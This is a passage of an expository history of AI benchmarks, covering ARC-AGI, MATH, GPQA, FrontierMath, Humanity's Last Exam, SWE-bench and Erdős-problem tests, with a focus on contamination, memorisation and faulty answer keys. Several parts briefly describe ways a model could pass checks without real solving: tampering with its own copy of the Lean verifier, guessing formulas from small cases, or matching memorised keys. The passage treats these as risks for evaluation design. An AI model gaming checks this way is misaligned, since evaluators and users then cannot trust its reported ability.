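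Chollet concluded from this that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training data and can't adapt to a really new problem. If so, larger models would have more patterns but still lack that ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, a short history of the benchmark, similarly treats the long time the benchmark stayed unsolved as evidence of a large gap between human and machine reasoning. Moskvichev and colleagues reached a more limited conclusion from their own tasks, on which GPT-4 averaged 19%. They called that impressive for a model not designed for such puzzles, but far below human performance.

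The most common objection is that people see a picture, while the models received rows of numbers. In the made-up task, a person sees the upright of the red L as a line. A model that reads the grid row by row gets three 2s spaced five numbers apart, or 30 apart if the grid is 30 cells wide. The model must reconstruct the shape before it can look for the rule, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledged that people bring a highly evolved visual system to the task, which none of the machine solvers had.

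The 2020 winner also received the grids as numbers, but its author had written operations that found the objects for it. GPT-4 had no such operations, so its low score doesn't show how much of the difficulty lay in reasoning and how much in perception. However, the systems that did well on ARC later in 2024 still received the puzzles as text, so the format can't have made the puzzles impossible for a language model.

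Another objection is that researchers typically gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o a puzzle and asked for the answer, with no training on ARC and no chance to check a rule against the demonstrations. A person who had to answer at first glance would do badly too. The search programs, by contrast, checked every pipeline against the demonstrations.

Some contestants got much better results from neural networks by changing how they applied them to each new puzzle. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a method that helped win an ARC contest in 2023. A network trained on ARC-style puzzles answers several altered versions of each new puzzle, such as rotated copies. The program then reverses the alterations and picks the most common answer. This multiplied the network's accuracy on the private tasks by 2.6. Briefly training the network on each new puzzle, a form of test-time training,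 roughly tripled the accuracy again.

Those gains came from specially trained networks, so they don't refute Chollet's criticism of language models as people then used them, but they do count against the broader claim that deep learning was the wrong approach to ARC. The scores up to mid-2024 are good evidence that enlarging a language model and asking it for an answer was not enough, but much weaker evidence about what a similar model could do if it had time to test possible solutions or could learn from the puzzle it was solving.

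## The fall of ARC-AGI-1, June to December 2024

On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes, for the benchmark they now called ARC-AGI (later ARC-AGI-1, once it had successors). The best score on the private tasks at the time was about 34%. In the launch announcement, ARC Prize (2024) repeated Chollet's criticism of language models and called for systems that learn during the test. Six months later, a system built on a language model scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks.

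To win the Grand Prize, a team had to score 85% on the 100 private tasks. Its program had to finish within 12 hours on a single graphics chip with no internet connection, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4o. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the computing power allowed for each entry at about $10. The organisers also ran a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for systems that used commercial models. It offered no prizes, allowed up to $10,000 of spending per entry, and used 100 semi-private tasks.

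### Sampling programs from GPT-4o

The first big result came soon after the launch, from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Instead of asking GPT-4o for the answer, which had produced a score of about 5%, Greenblatt asked it to write programs. For each puzzle, his method went roughly like this:

1. Show GPT-4o the demonstrations and ask for a Python program that turns each input grid into its output grid.
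2. Repeat the request until there are about 2,000 programs.
3. Run every program on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs.
4. Return the most promising failures to GPT-4o and ask it to fix them.
5. Run the programs that best fit the demonstrations on the test input, and choose the answers to submit from their results.

In the made-up puzzle from the previous section, the rule was to keep the larger shape and mirror it. A program that does this passes step 3, but so does one that compares only the red shape with the blue one. The second program fails on the test grid because the shapes there are green and yellow. Checking against the demonstrations removes most bad programs, but a program that passes may still have the wrong rule.

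GPT-4o could already write Python and generate plausible programs from the demonstrations, so Greenblatt, unlike the 2020 winner, did not need to write a set of grid operations by hand.

ARC Prize reported that Greenblatt's system scored 43% on the semi-private tasks and 42% on the public evaluation tasks, within the $10,000 limit. Greenblatt had claimed 50% in the title of his write-up. His system was not clearly better than older methods, because a contestant called alijs reached 40% on the private tasks that year with brute-force search and no language model.

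Generating more programs raised accuracy, but at a steeply rising cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that each doubling of the number of programs added about the same number of points. Chollet and colleagues estimated that scoring 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars. Reaching that number from Greenblatt's 2,048 takes between 15 and 16 doublings, or about 2.7 points per doubling if the trend continues that far.

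Jeremy Berman later took first place on the public leaderboard, scoring 53.6% on the semi-private tasks with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an evolutionary search. He wrote in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that Greenblatt's result had made him wonder whether existing models could go further.

### Training on each puzzle

The best contest entries relied on test-time training, in which the program adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, for each new puzzle. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman introduced the method to ARC in 2023. Their team, MindsAI, did not publish its 2024 version, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, described a similar system in detail:

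1. Before the test, train a language model on many synthetic ARC-style puzzles.
2. Take a new puzzle with, say, three demonstrations. Hide the output of one and use the other two as the demonstrations. Doing this with each in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
3. Make more practice puzzles by rotating or flipping the grids, swapping the colours and reordering the demonstrations. The experiments used at most 250 for each puzzle.
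4. Train the model briefly on these. Only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, changes, and each puzzle gets its own.
5. Have the model answer several altered versions of the real puzzle, reverse the alterations, and submit the two answers that come up most often.

The alterations work because the program changes every grid in a puzzle in the same way. If it turns the made-up puzzle on its side, the left-to-right mirror image becomes a top-to-bottom one, and this new rule holds in every demonstration. The model therefore gets many examples of the same kind of change without seeing the answer to the real puzzle.

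Test-time training raised the model's score on the 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. In a smaller experiment on 80 of those tasks, the model solved fewer than half as many when training left out the rotations, flips and colour swaps. The same method brought another team's model to 53.0%. Adding that team's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, slightly above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues had found for the average person with two attempts.

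But the combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, about 15 points below its public score of 62.8% on the leaderboard. The organisers treated any gap above ten points as a sign of overfitting. Akyürek and colleagues suggested that the semi-private tasks might differ more from the training material, and acknowledged that their base model might have been trained on public tasks posted online. The organisers had anecdotal evidence that the two sets differed in difficulty, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

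The contest's first prize went to a team called the ARChitects, whose system scored 53.5% on the private tasks. It too used test-time training, with a careful method for choosing between possible answers. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, describe how it works. The program first collects every output grid that the model considers likely enough in at least one altered version of the puzzle. It then scores each candidate s by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives it across all m versions:

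score(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₘ(s)

Suppose candidate A gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 on three versions of a task, and candidate B gets 0.4 on each. Multiplying the probabilities gives A a score of 0.0081 and B a score of 0.064, so the program ranks B higher even though A looked better in two of the three versions. This penalises mistakes that look plausible only in some versions, since a correct answer should still look plausible after a rotation or a change of colours. The system described in the 2025 paper solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks for about two cents each.

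MindsAI had the highest contest score, 55.5%, but was ineligible for a prize because it kept its code private. Nobody won the Grand Prize. ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) reported that the organisers raised it to $600,000 in September, when the best score was 46%. The contest attracted 1,430 teams, compared with 913 in 2020, so extra attention may explain part of the progress. ARC Prize (2024) said when it announced the winners in December that the benchmark had survived five months of intense scrutiny, and called this strong evidence that no solution yet existed.

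### Long reasoning and o3-preview

OpenAI had meanwhile been developing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but published few details. The first model, o1-preview, appeared in September. It scored 18% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but took about 14 times as long per puzzle.

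On 20 December, ARC Prize and OpenAI presented results for a much stronger model, which OpenAI then called o3 and which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The outline of its method is known, though not the details:

1. The model receives a short text prompt containing the puzzle.
2. It writes a long chain of reasoning and ends with an output grid. This is one sample.
3. It repeats this independently, six times per puzzle in one test and 1,024 times in the other.
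4. It submits the answer that most of the samples agree on.

Step 4 comes from *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), in which Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had tested ARC-style puzzles on people and machines, gave her understanding of the procedure. If she is right, nobody told the model which of its 1,024 samples were correct, so it did not get 1,024 chances at the answer. Voting can still make a weak solver strong. If 30% of the samples give the right grid and the wrong ones are scattered over many different grids, the right grid wins the vote.

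ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks with six samples and 87.5% with 1,024. The six-sample run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, but the larger run used 172 times as much computing power and far exceeded the limit.

| System | Score on hidden tasks | Score on public evaluation tasks | Cost of the hidden test |
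|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, programs from GPT-4o | 43% (semi-private) | 42% | up to $10,000 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, combined system | 47.5% (semi-private) | 62.8% | up to $10,000 |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% (private) | 71.6% (2025 version) | about $10 |
| MindsAI | 55.5% (private) | not reported | about $10 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% (semi-private) | 82.8% | $2,680 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% (semi-private) | 91.5% | $456,000 |

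The cost figures for o3-preview are estimates of what a customer would have paid. The first estimate for the smaller run was about $20 per puzzle, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives about $3,460 per puzzle for the larger run. In December 2025, ARC Prize recalculated both using the prices of a later model, o3-pro, and got $26 and $4,560.

On the semi-private tasks, each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in both runs. The extra computing power therefore went into more attempts at each puzzle rather than longer reasoning, and it raised the score by 11.8 points.

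The larger run passed the 85% mark but could not have won the Grand Prize, because o3-preview ran on OpenAI's servers and the contest allowed no internet access. ARC Prize noted in the same post that a large set of low-compute contest entries could together score 81% on the private tasks. It did not explain how conflicting answers from these entries were resolved, but the benchmark was close to saturation even without o3-preview.

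The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven puzzles as wrong because the model returned no answer. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March, it scored 1.9% at low and 2.9% at medium.

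OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model with less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had also adapted it for chat and other products, and said it had not trained it directly on ARC. Anyone who bought access to o3 because of the December result therefore got a much weaker model, at least on these puzzles. It is unclear how much each change contributed to the drop, because OpenAI made them all at once.

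### Did training on public puzzles spoil the result?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. Critics said this undermined the result, since the test is meant to use unfamiliar puzzles and the model had practised on similar ones. Mitchell had made a similar complaint about the year's contest winners, which had also trained extensively on such puzzles. She wanted to know whether o3 could do as well without ARC training.

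The training also makes comparisons between models misleading. If OpenAI did not give GPT-4o similar training, part of o3-preview's gain over it may come from practice on ARC rather than a better way of reasoning.

Defenders replied that the public training set exists for systems to train on. Chollet and colleagues say its tasks show the format and let a system learn the core knowledge it will need. The hidden tasks are harder and follow different rules. Other entrants had also trained on much more ARC-style material than OpenAI was known to have used. One collection of synthetic puzzles available to them had 400,000 tasks, and MindsAI had trained its model on the public evaluation set as well.

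OpenAI broke no rule, as its defenders say, but the critics are right that it trained specifically for the benchmark, so the score can't show developer-aware generalisation. It remains unclear how much the preparation helped.

o3-preview could not have earned its published scores by reciting answers from the training set, because the hidden tasks have different answers. It scored only four to seven points higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones, within the organisers' ten-point margin. The semi-private tasks could have leaked, since ARC Prize had already sent them to OpenAI's servers to test GPT-4o and o1-preview, but the scores show no sign of a leak.

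The released o3 scored 53% without direct training on ARC, about ten times GPT-4o's score. Both models probably had some indirect exposure, because the public tasks are online. The 300 training tasks are therefore unlikely to account for most of the rise since GPT-4o, though they might account for much of the difference between 53% and 75.7%.

Measuring the effect of the 300 tasks would require training the same model without them and testing it with the same number of samples. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it had not tested such a version. It also had no details of the training, such as whether OpenAI had rewarded the model for solving the tasks or had generated variations of them. The number of tasks is slightly uncertain too, because ARC Prize's April 2025 post says that the training included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be more tasks than the training set contains.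 This is probably looser wording. Without more information from OpenAI, nobody outside the company can say how much the ARC training raised the score.

### The objection from cost

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud work at Lab42, the Swiss research institute that ran the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They objected mainly that ARC puzzles allow a system to try an enormous number of rules and check each one against the demonstrations before answering. Many practical problems don't allow this. A robot that presses the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink, and a self-driving car may not get another chance after a mistake. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3-preview's score came from knowledge and computing power, not intelligence.

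This is a good argument against giving much weight to the 87.5%, which took 1,024 samples per puzzle. It is less convincing against the 75.7%, which o3-preview reached with six samples per puzzle, while Greenblatt needed about 2,000 programs per puzzle to reach 43%. The model could try and reject many rules within a single sample, but a person working on a hard puzzle does the same, and it is not obvious why that should count against either.

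Pfister and Jud also relied on Chollet's guess about how o3-preview worked, which was that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which were promising. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that o1 and o3 might each be a single language model producing text in the normal way. Mitchell quoted both and did not know who was right. She at first called the method "brute-force compute" but withdrew the term because the language model was making informed guesses rather than trying every possibility.

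o3-preview's cost was a limitation. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, around a fifth of its estimate for the model's cheaper run. The ARChitects' later system came within about 11 points of that run on the public evaluation tasks at two cents a puzzle, though unlike o3-preview it was specialised for ARC. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* set out to check whether a system had found the intended rule, which a correct grid does not prove.

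### How Chollet's view changed

When ARC Prize launched in June, Chollet described systems like GPT-4o as essentially memorising millions of patterns, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. In September, ARC Prize made a similar criticism of o1-preview, saying that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning and would still struggle with problems that required entirely new reasoning.

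In December, Chollet called o3-preview "a genuine breakthrough" and said it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He had clearly changed his mind since September, and now thought that the o series, which includes o1, had fixed the basic weakness of language models by combining things its models already knew into a new solution for each task.

He did not change his mind about older models, arguing that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. He also argued that the improvement showed the importance of architecture, or how a system is built. The low scores of earlier models support the first claim, but the second depends on how o3-preview worked. If Lambert's guess was correct, o3-preview was still a language model, and it improved because of new training and more time to reason, not a fundamentally different design.

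Chollet still denied that o3-preview was AGI. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find very easy. Its chains of reasoning were in ordinary language, so a computer could not run them to check whether they worked, as it could with Greenblatt's programs. Chollet also believed that the model depended on examples of reasoning written by people and could not have learned to reason on its own. By his standard, AGI would have arrived when people could no longer create tasks that were easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

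He added that ARC-AGI had never been a conclusive test for AGI. That is reasonable, since a system without general intelligence can pass a test that requires only part of it. But the launch announcement had called ARC-AGI the only AI test that measures general intelligence, which encouraged people to think a pass would mean more.

Chollet also predicted, based on early tests, that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large amount of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released o3 scored under 3%, but it was a weaker model with less computing power than the version he had in mind.

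## Expert-level questions in science, mathematics and code, 2021 to 2026

ARC's puzzles are unfamiliar to machines but easy for people. Other researchers tried to prevent memorisation by writing questions so hard that few people could answer them, and some also kept the questions secret.

### MATH and GPQA

MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, relied on difficulty alone to resist memorisation. Its 12,500 problems came from secondary-school competitions and were public, along with worked solutions. The best model at the time got 6.9% of them right.

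Jacob Steinhardt, one of MATH's creators, commissioned forecasts of how quickly scores on the benchmark would rise. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, so the progress they had expected over four years took one. Google had trained Minerva on a large collection of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The forecasts were probably too low partly because earlier scores were a poor guide to what such training could do.

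By late 2024, the leading models' scores on MATH were almost indistinguishable, according to Sina's article on FrontierMath, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Because MATH's problems and solutions were public, the scores alone can't show how much of the improvement in scores came from memorisation. Researchers have since investigated memorisation using new and altered versions of mathematics tests. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Of the 25 benchmarks in their survey on which no model had reached 80%, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025.

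GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its authors called it "Google-proof", the same term that Levesque and his co-authors had used for the Winograd schemas, but they also tested the claim on people:

1. A specialist with a doctorate, or studying for one, wrote a question.
2. A second specialist in the same field answered it and suggested changes.
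3. The writer revised the question, and another specialist tried the new version.
4. Three people with similar training in other fields tried it. They could search the web but not use a chatbot, and typically spent about half an hour on each question.

The specialists scored 65%, GPT-4 39% and the outsiders 34%, where guessing gives 25%. The outsiders' low score is good evidence that a capable person could not just look up the answers in 2023. It is little help in judging later models, which may have trained on the questions after they were published.

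Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed GPQA Diamond scores for six models from three companies, ranging from 92.6% to 96.0%. The highest and lowest scores differ by about seven questions. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is about 0.93 out of 1 for these results, so GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the best models. The human scores above are for the full set, so they can't be compared directly with scores on a subset chosen partly because outsiders failed it.

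### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its original, unpublished problems. The base set had 300 problems in three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly as hard as a difficult undergraduate or olympiad problem, Tier 2 is for graduate students, and Tier 3 is like the exploratory problems a doctoral student might work on. Terence Tao, who saw some of the research-level problems, thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest tier for several years. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in the first tests.

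In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program compares this with the answer on file. The model does not have to submit a proof.

This makes answers easy to mark, but it leaves room for shortcuts. Suppose a problem asks how many arrangements of 500 objects satisfy some condition. A mathematician would prove a general formula, but a model might use a computer to count the arrangements for 1, 2, 3 and 4 objects, guess the formula from the pattern and apply it to 500. The answer may be right even though the model has not proved the formula.

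In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post written a few weeks later, argues that people had read too much into the score. It recalls that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was shocked and expected o3 to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also notes that o3-mini, a smaller model that the public could try, scored 32% when it could use Python. A score of 25% could also have come largely from the easier tiers.

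#### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of it, but few people knew this until the o3 announcement. In January 2025, critics objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

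Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, access to the problems could have helped it. A developer can use a test to choose between versions of a model without training on its questions, and seeing the problems makes targeted training easier.

Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath solutions and problems from OpenAI, which allows a rough check for memorisation. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. If OpenAI's models had learned these solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company had.

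| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The difference in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction a leak would produce, but the difference in Tier 4 is larger and in the opposite direction. Epoch AI did not consider either statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. There is no sign in these results that OpenAI's models were reciting solutions, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

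Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which did not have OpenAI's access to the problems. Its model Claude Fable 5 led the FrontierMath rankings in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a company could reach the top without that access.

#### The corrected set

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. Sina reports that Epoch AI began its own audit after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one.

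The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. That left 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Scores rose but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts.

Language models were used to correct this test for language models, and the mathematicians' review should have kept them from replacing correct answers with wrong ones. The review offers less protection against errors that the models missed. If a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem, it is unlikely to flag the answer, and its own wrong answer is still scored as correct.

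#### The saturation of Tier 4

Epoch AI created Tier 4 because models were catching up with the first three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 original problems. Sina describes each as the result of a few weeks' research, condensed into a question that a program can mark. At the launch in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. All the models together had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI wrote on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

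Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, so corrections account for part of the rise, but they can't account for most of it because GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 83.0% on the corrected set and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%.

Those lower scores also show that "saturated" means something different here than in the first section. Epoch AI meant that AI had now solved every problem at least once. But the five models in OpenAI's comparison were still 24 points apart, and Akhtar and colleagues' index is only about 0.18 for them. Tier 4 can still separate Astra from weaker models, but it can't do much to show whether a later model is better, because Astra missed the equivalent of one problem in 41.

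Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His account covers only one problem, but it is useful because a correct answer gets the same score whether the model derived it or found it through a lucky pattern. His account, the secrecy of the problems and the results of companies that had no access to them make recall an unlikely explanation for the rise. Targeted training remains possible, since developers had known for almost two years that their models needed to answer difficult mathematics questions with a number or formula.

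### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, including classics and chemistry. To make the exam hard, the organisers tested each proposed question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed it.

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong guarantees low scores at launch, but it also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have the wrong answer attached. The models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so the filter keeps 190 of those. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240), and reviewers have to find them among questions that are hard even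 for specialists.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The organisers later put the figure at about 18% for a similar group of subjects. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, and both are inexact because specialists can disagree about whether an answer is wrong.

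The best score in the exam's published results was 8.0%, without tools. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, both with tools, which typically include web search and a way to run code. The rise from 8.0% to 65.0% therefore reflects both better models and access to tools. Web search also creates a risk that models will find the exam's questions online, since most of them are public. Some developers also report scores for the text questions alone. These are not comparable with scores on the full exam, because about one question in seven includes an image.

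### SWE-bench and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 tasks from real open-source projects, each based on a bug report or feature request that a programmer has since resolved. The model receives the report or request along with the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after professional programmers had screened the tasks, and GPT-4o solved about a third of them.

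OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in July. The audits dealt with models' prior exposure to the tasks and with faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

Exposure is likely because the original programmers' solutions are public. A tester can check for it by giving a model a small part of a task and seeing whether it supplies details it could not have worked out. In February, leading models from several companies sometimes reproduced the original solution or specific wording from the task. A model might independently find the same one-line correction, but is very unlikely to come up with the same comments and variable names.

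A faulty test can reject a working solution because it checks for something that wasn't in the task description. Suppose a task asks for a function that calculates how old a file is, and the hidden test accepts only the name the original programmer used, `file_age`. A model that writes a correct function called `get_age` fails, which gives an advantage to models that have seen the original code and remember the name.

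SWE-bench Pro includes private code and projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them. This makes it less likely that models saw the code in training, but it does not make the hidden tests fairer.

### How wrong answers limit an honest score

Faulty tests and wrong answer keys have the same effect on scores. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and its answer key is wrong for 20 of them. The table shows four systems that might take it. The good solver can solve 160 of the 180 questions with correct keys, and its answers never match a wrong key.

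| System | Sound questions marked right (of 180) | Faulty questions marked right (of 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good solver | 160 | 0 | 80% |
| Perfect solver | 180 | 0 | 90% |
| Good solver that remembers half the key | 170 | 10 | 90% |
| Any system that remembers the whole key | 180 | 20 | 100% |

If the key to a 200-question test has 20 wrong answers, a solver that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A system that scores 96% has 192 answers marked right, so at least 12 of them must match wrong answers in the key. If those answers are long numbers, the system has probably seen the key. But it may instead have made the same natural mistake as whoever wrote the question, or the question may be ambiguous and the key may give one reasonable reading. On a multiple-choice test, a weak system can also match some wrong answers by guessing.

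The third row shows that a score at or below the limit can still include memorised answers. This system remembers 90 of the sound answers and works out 80 of the other 90, and it scores the same as the perfect solver. Once testers have found the 20 faulty questions, they can tell the two systems apart by checking how often each gave the wrong answer in the key. This makes the old key worth keeping after a test is corrected.

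If about a third of the problems in the original FrontierMath had fatal errors, an honest solver could have scored only about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 was below that limit, so the errors give no reason to suspect the score. But they do affect what people concluded from the problems models failed to solve. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. More attempts seemed unlikely to help much, since 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that had not been solved elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* treated the rest as beyond the models of the day. Some of those problems were no doubt too hard, but others may have looked unsolvable only because the answer on file was wrong.

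### Problems that nobody had solved

A benchmark can avoid both recall and wrong answer keys by asking questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI did this in September 2026 with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open. He wanted problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He had criticised using his whole catalogue as a benchmark, because many of its problems were obscure and turned out to need only small changes to known methods.

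Without an answer key, the test needs another way to check solutions. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof:

1. The model receives a conjecture written in Lean. It can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet.
2. It has one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, to prove the conjecture or its opposite.
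3. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement and has not added any assumptions.
4. The program then runs the whole proof through Lean's core again, so that the model can't pass by tampering with its own copy of the software.

A submission that passes is almost certainly a valid proof. The remaining weak point is the translation of each conjecture into Lean, because a correct proof of a mistranslated statement does not solve the problem. Fifty of the translations came from an existing public collection. AI produced the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

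Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models tested solved none. Epoch AI's less systematic attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts but solved two others only once in three, so a single attempt gives a rather noisy result.

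Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős test, but the difference is not a measure of memorisation. The Tier 4 problems were known to have solutions, while mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the Erdős conjectures. The Erdős test also requires a formal proof, which can take far more work than the mathematics itself. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it could not formalise within $300.

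A model can't recite the solution to a problem that is really open, but it can be hard to know whether one is. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. His website had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. For the new test he chose mostly problems that had received a lot of attention, which makes a forgotten solution less likely.

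A new solution also doesn't have to contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to decide whether a solution contains a new idea. By Chollet's standard, solving an open problem is still much better evidence of generalisation than a high score on familiar questions, since neither the model nor its developer could have known the answer. However, the model could still have been extensively prepared in the methods it used.

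#### Other tests with unsolved or unpublished problems

HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems require an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties, so no formal proof is needed. Most open problems don't have this form. Some of the objects may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its Open Problems cannot be solved as posed, so a perfect score is probably impossible. The Erdős test avoids this problem in most cases by accepting a disproof.

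First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published, so the organisers know that each has a fairly short proof. In its second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could judge originality and clarity as well as correctness, but they would have to repeat this work for each new system.

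#### How quickly open problems stop being open

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers produced by one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which would be about 6% of all the problems attempted. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

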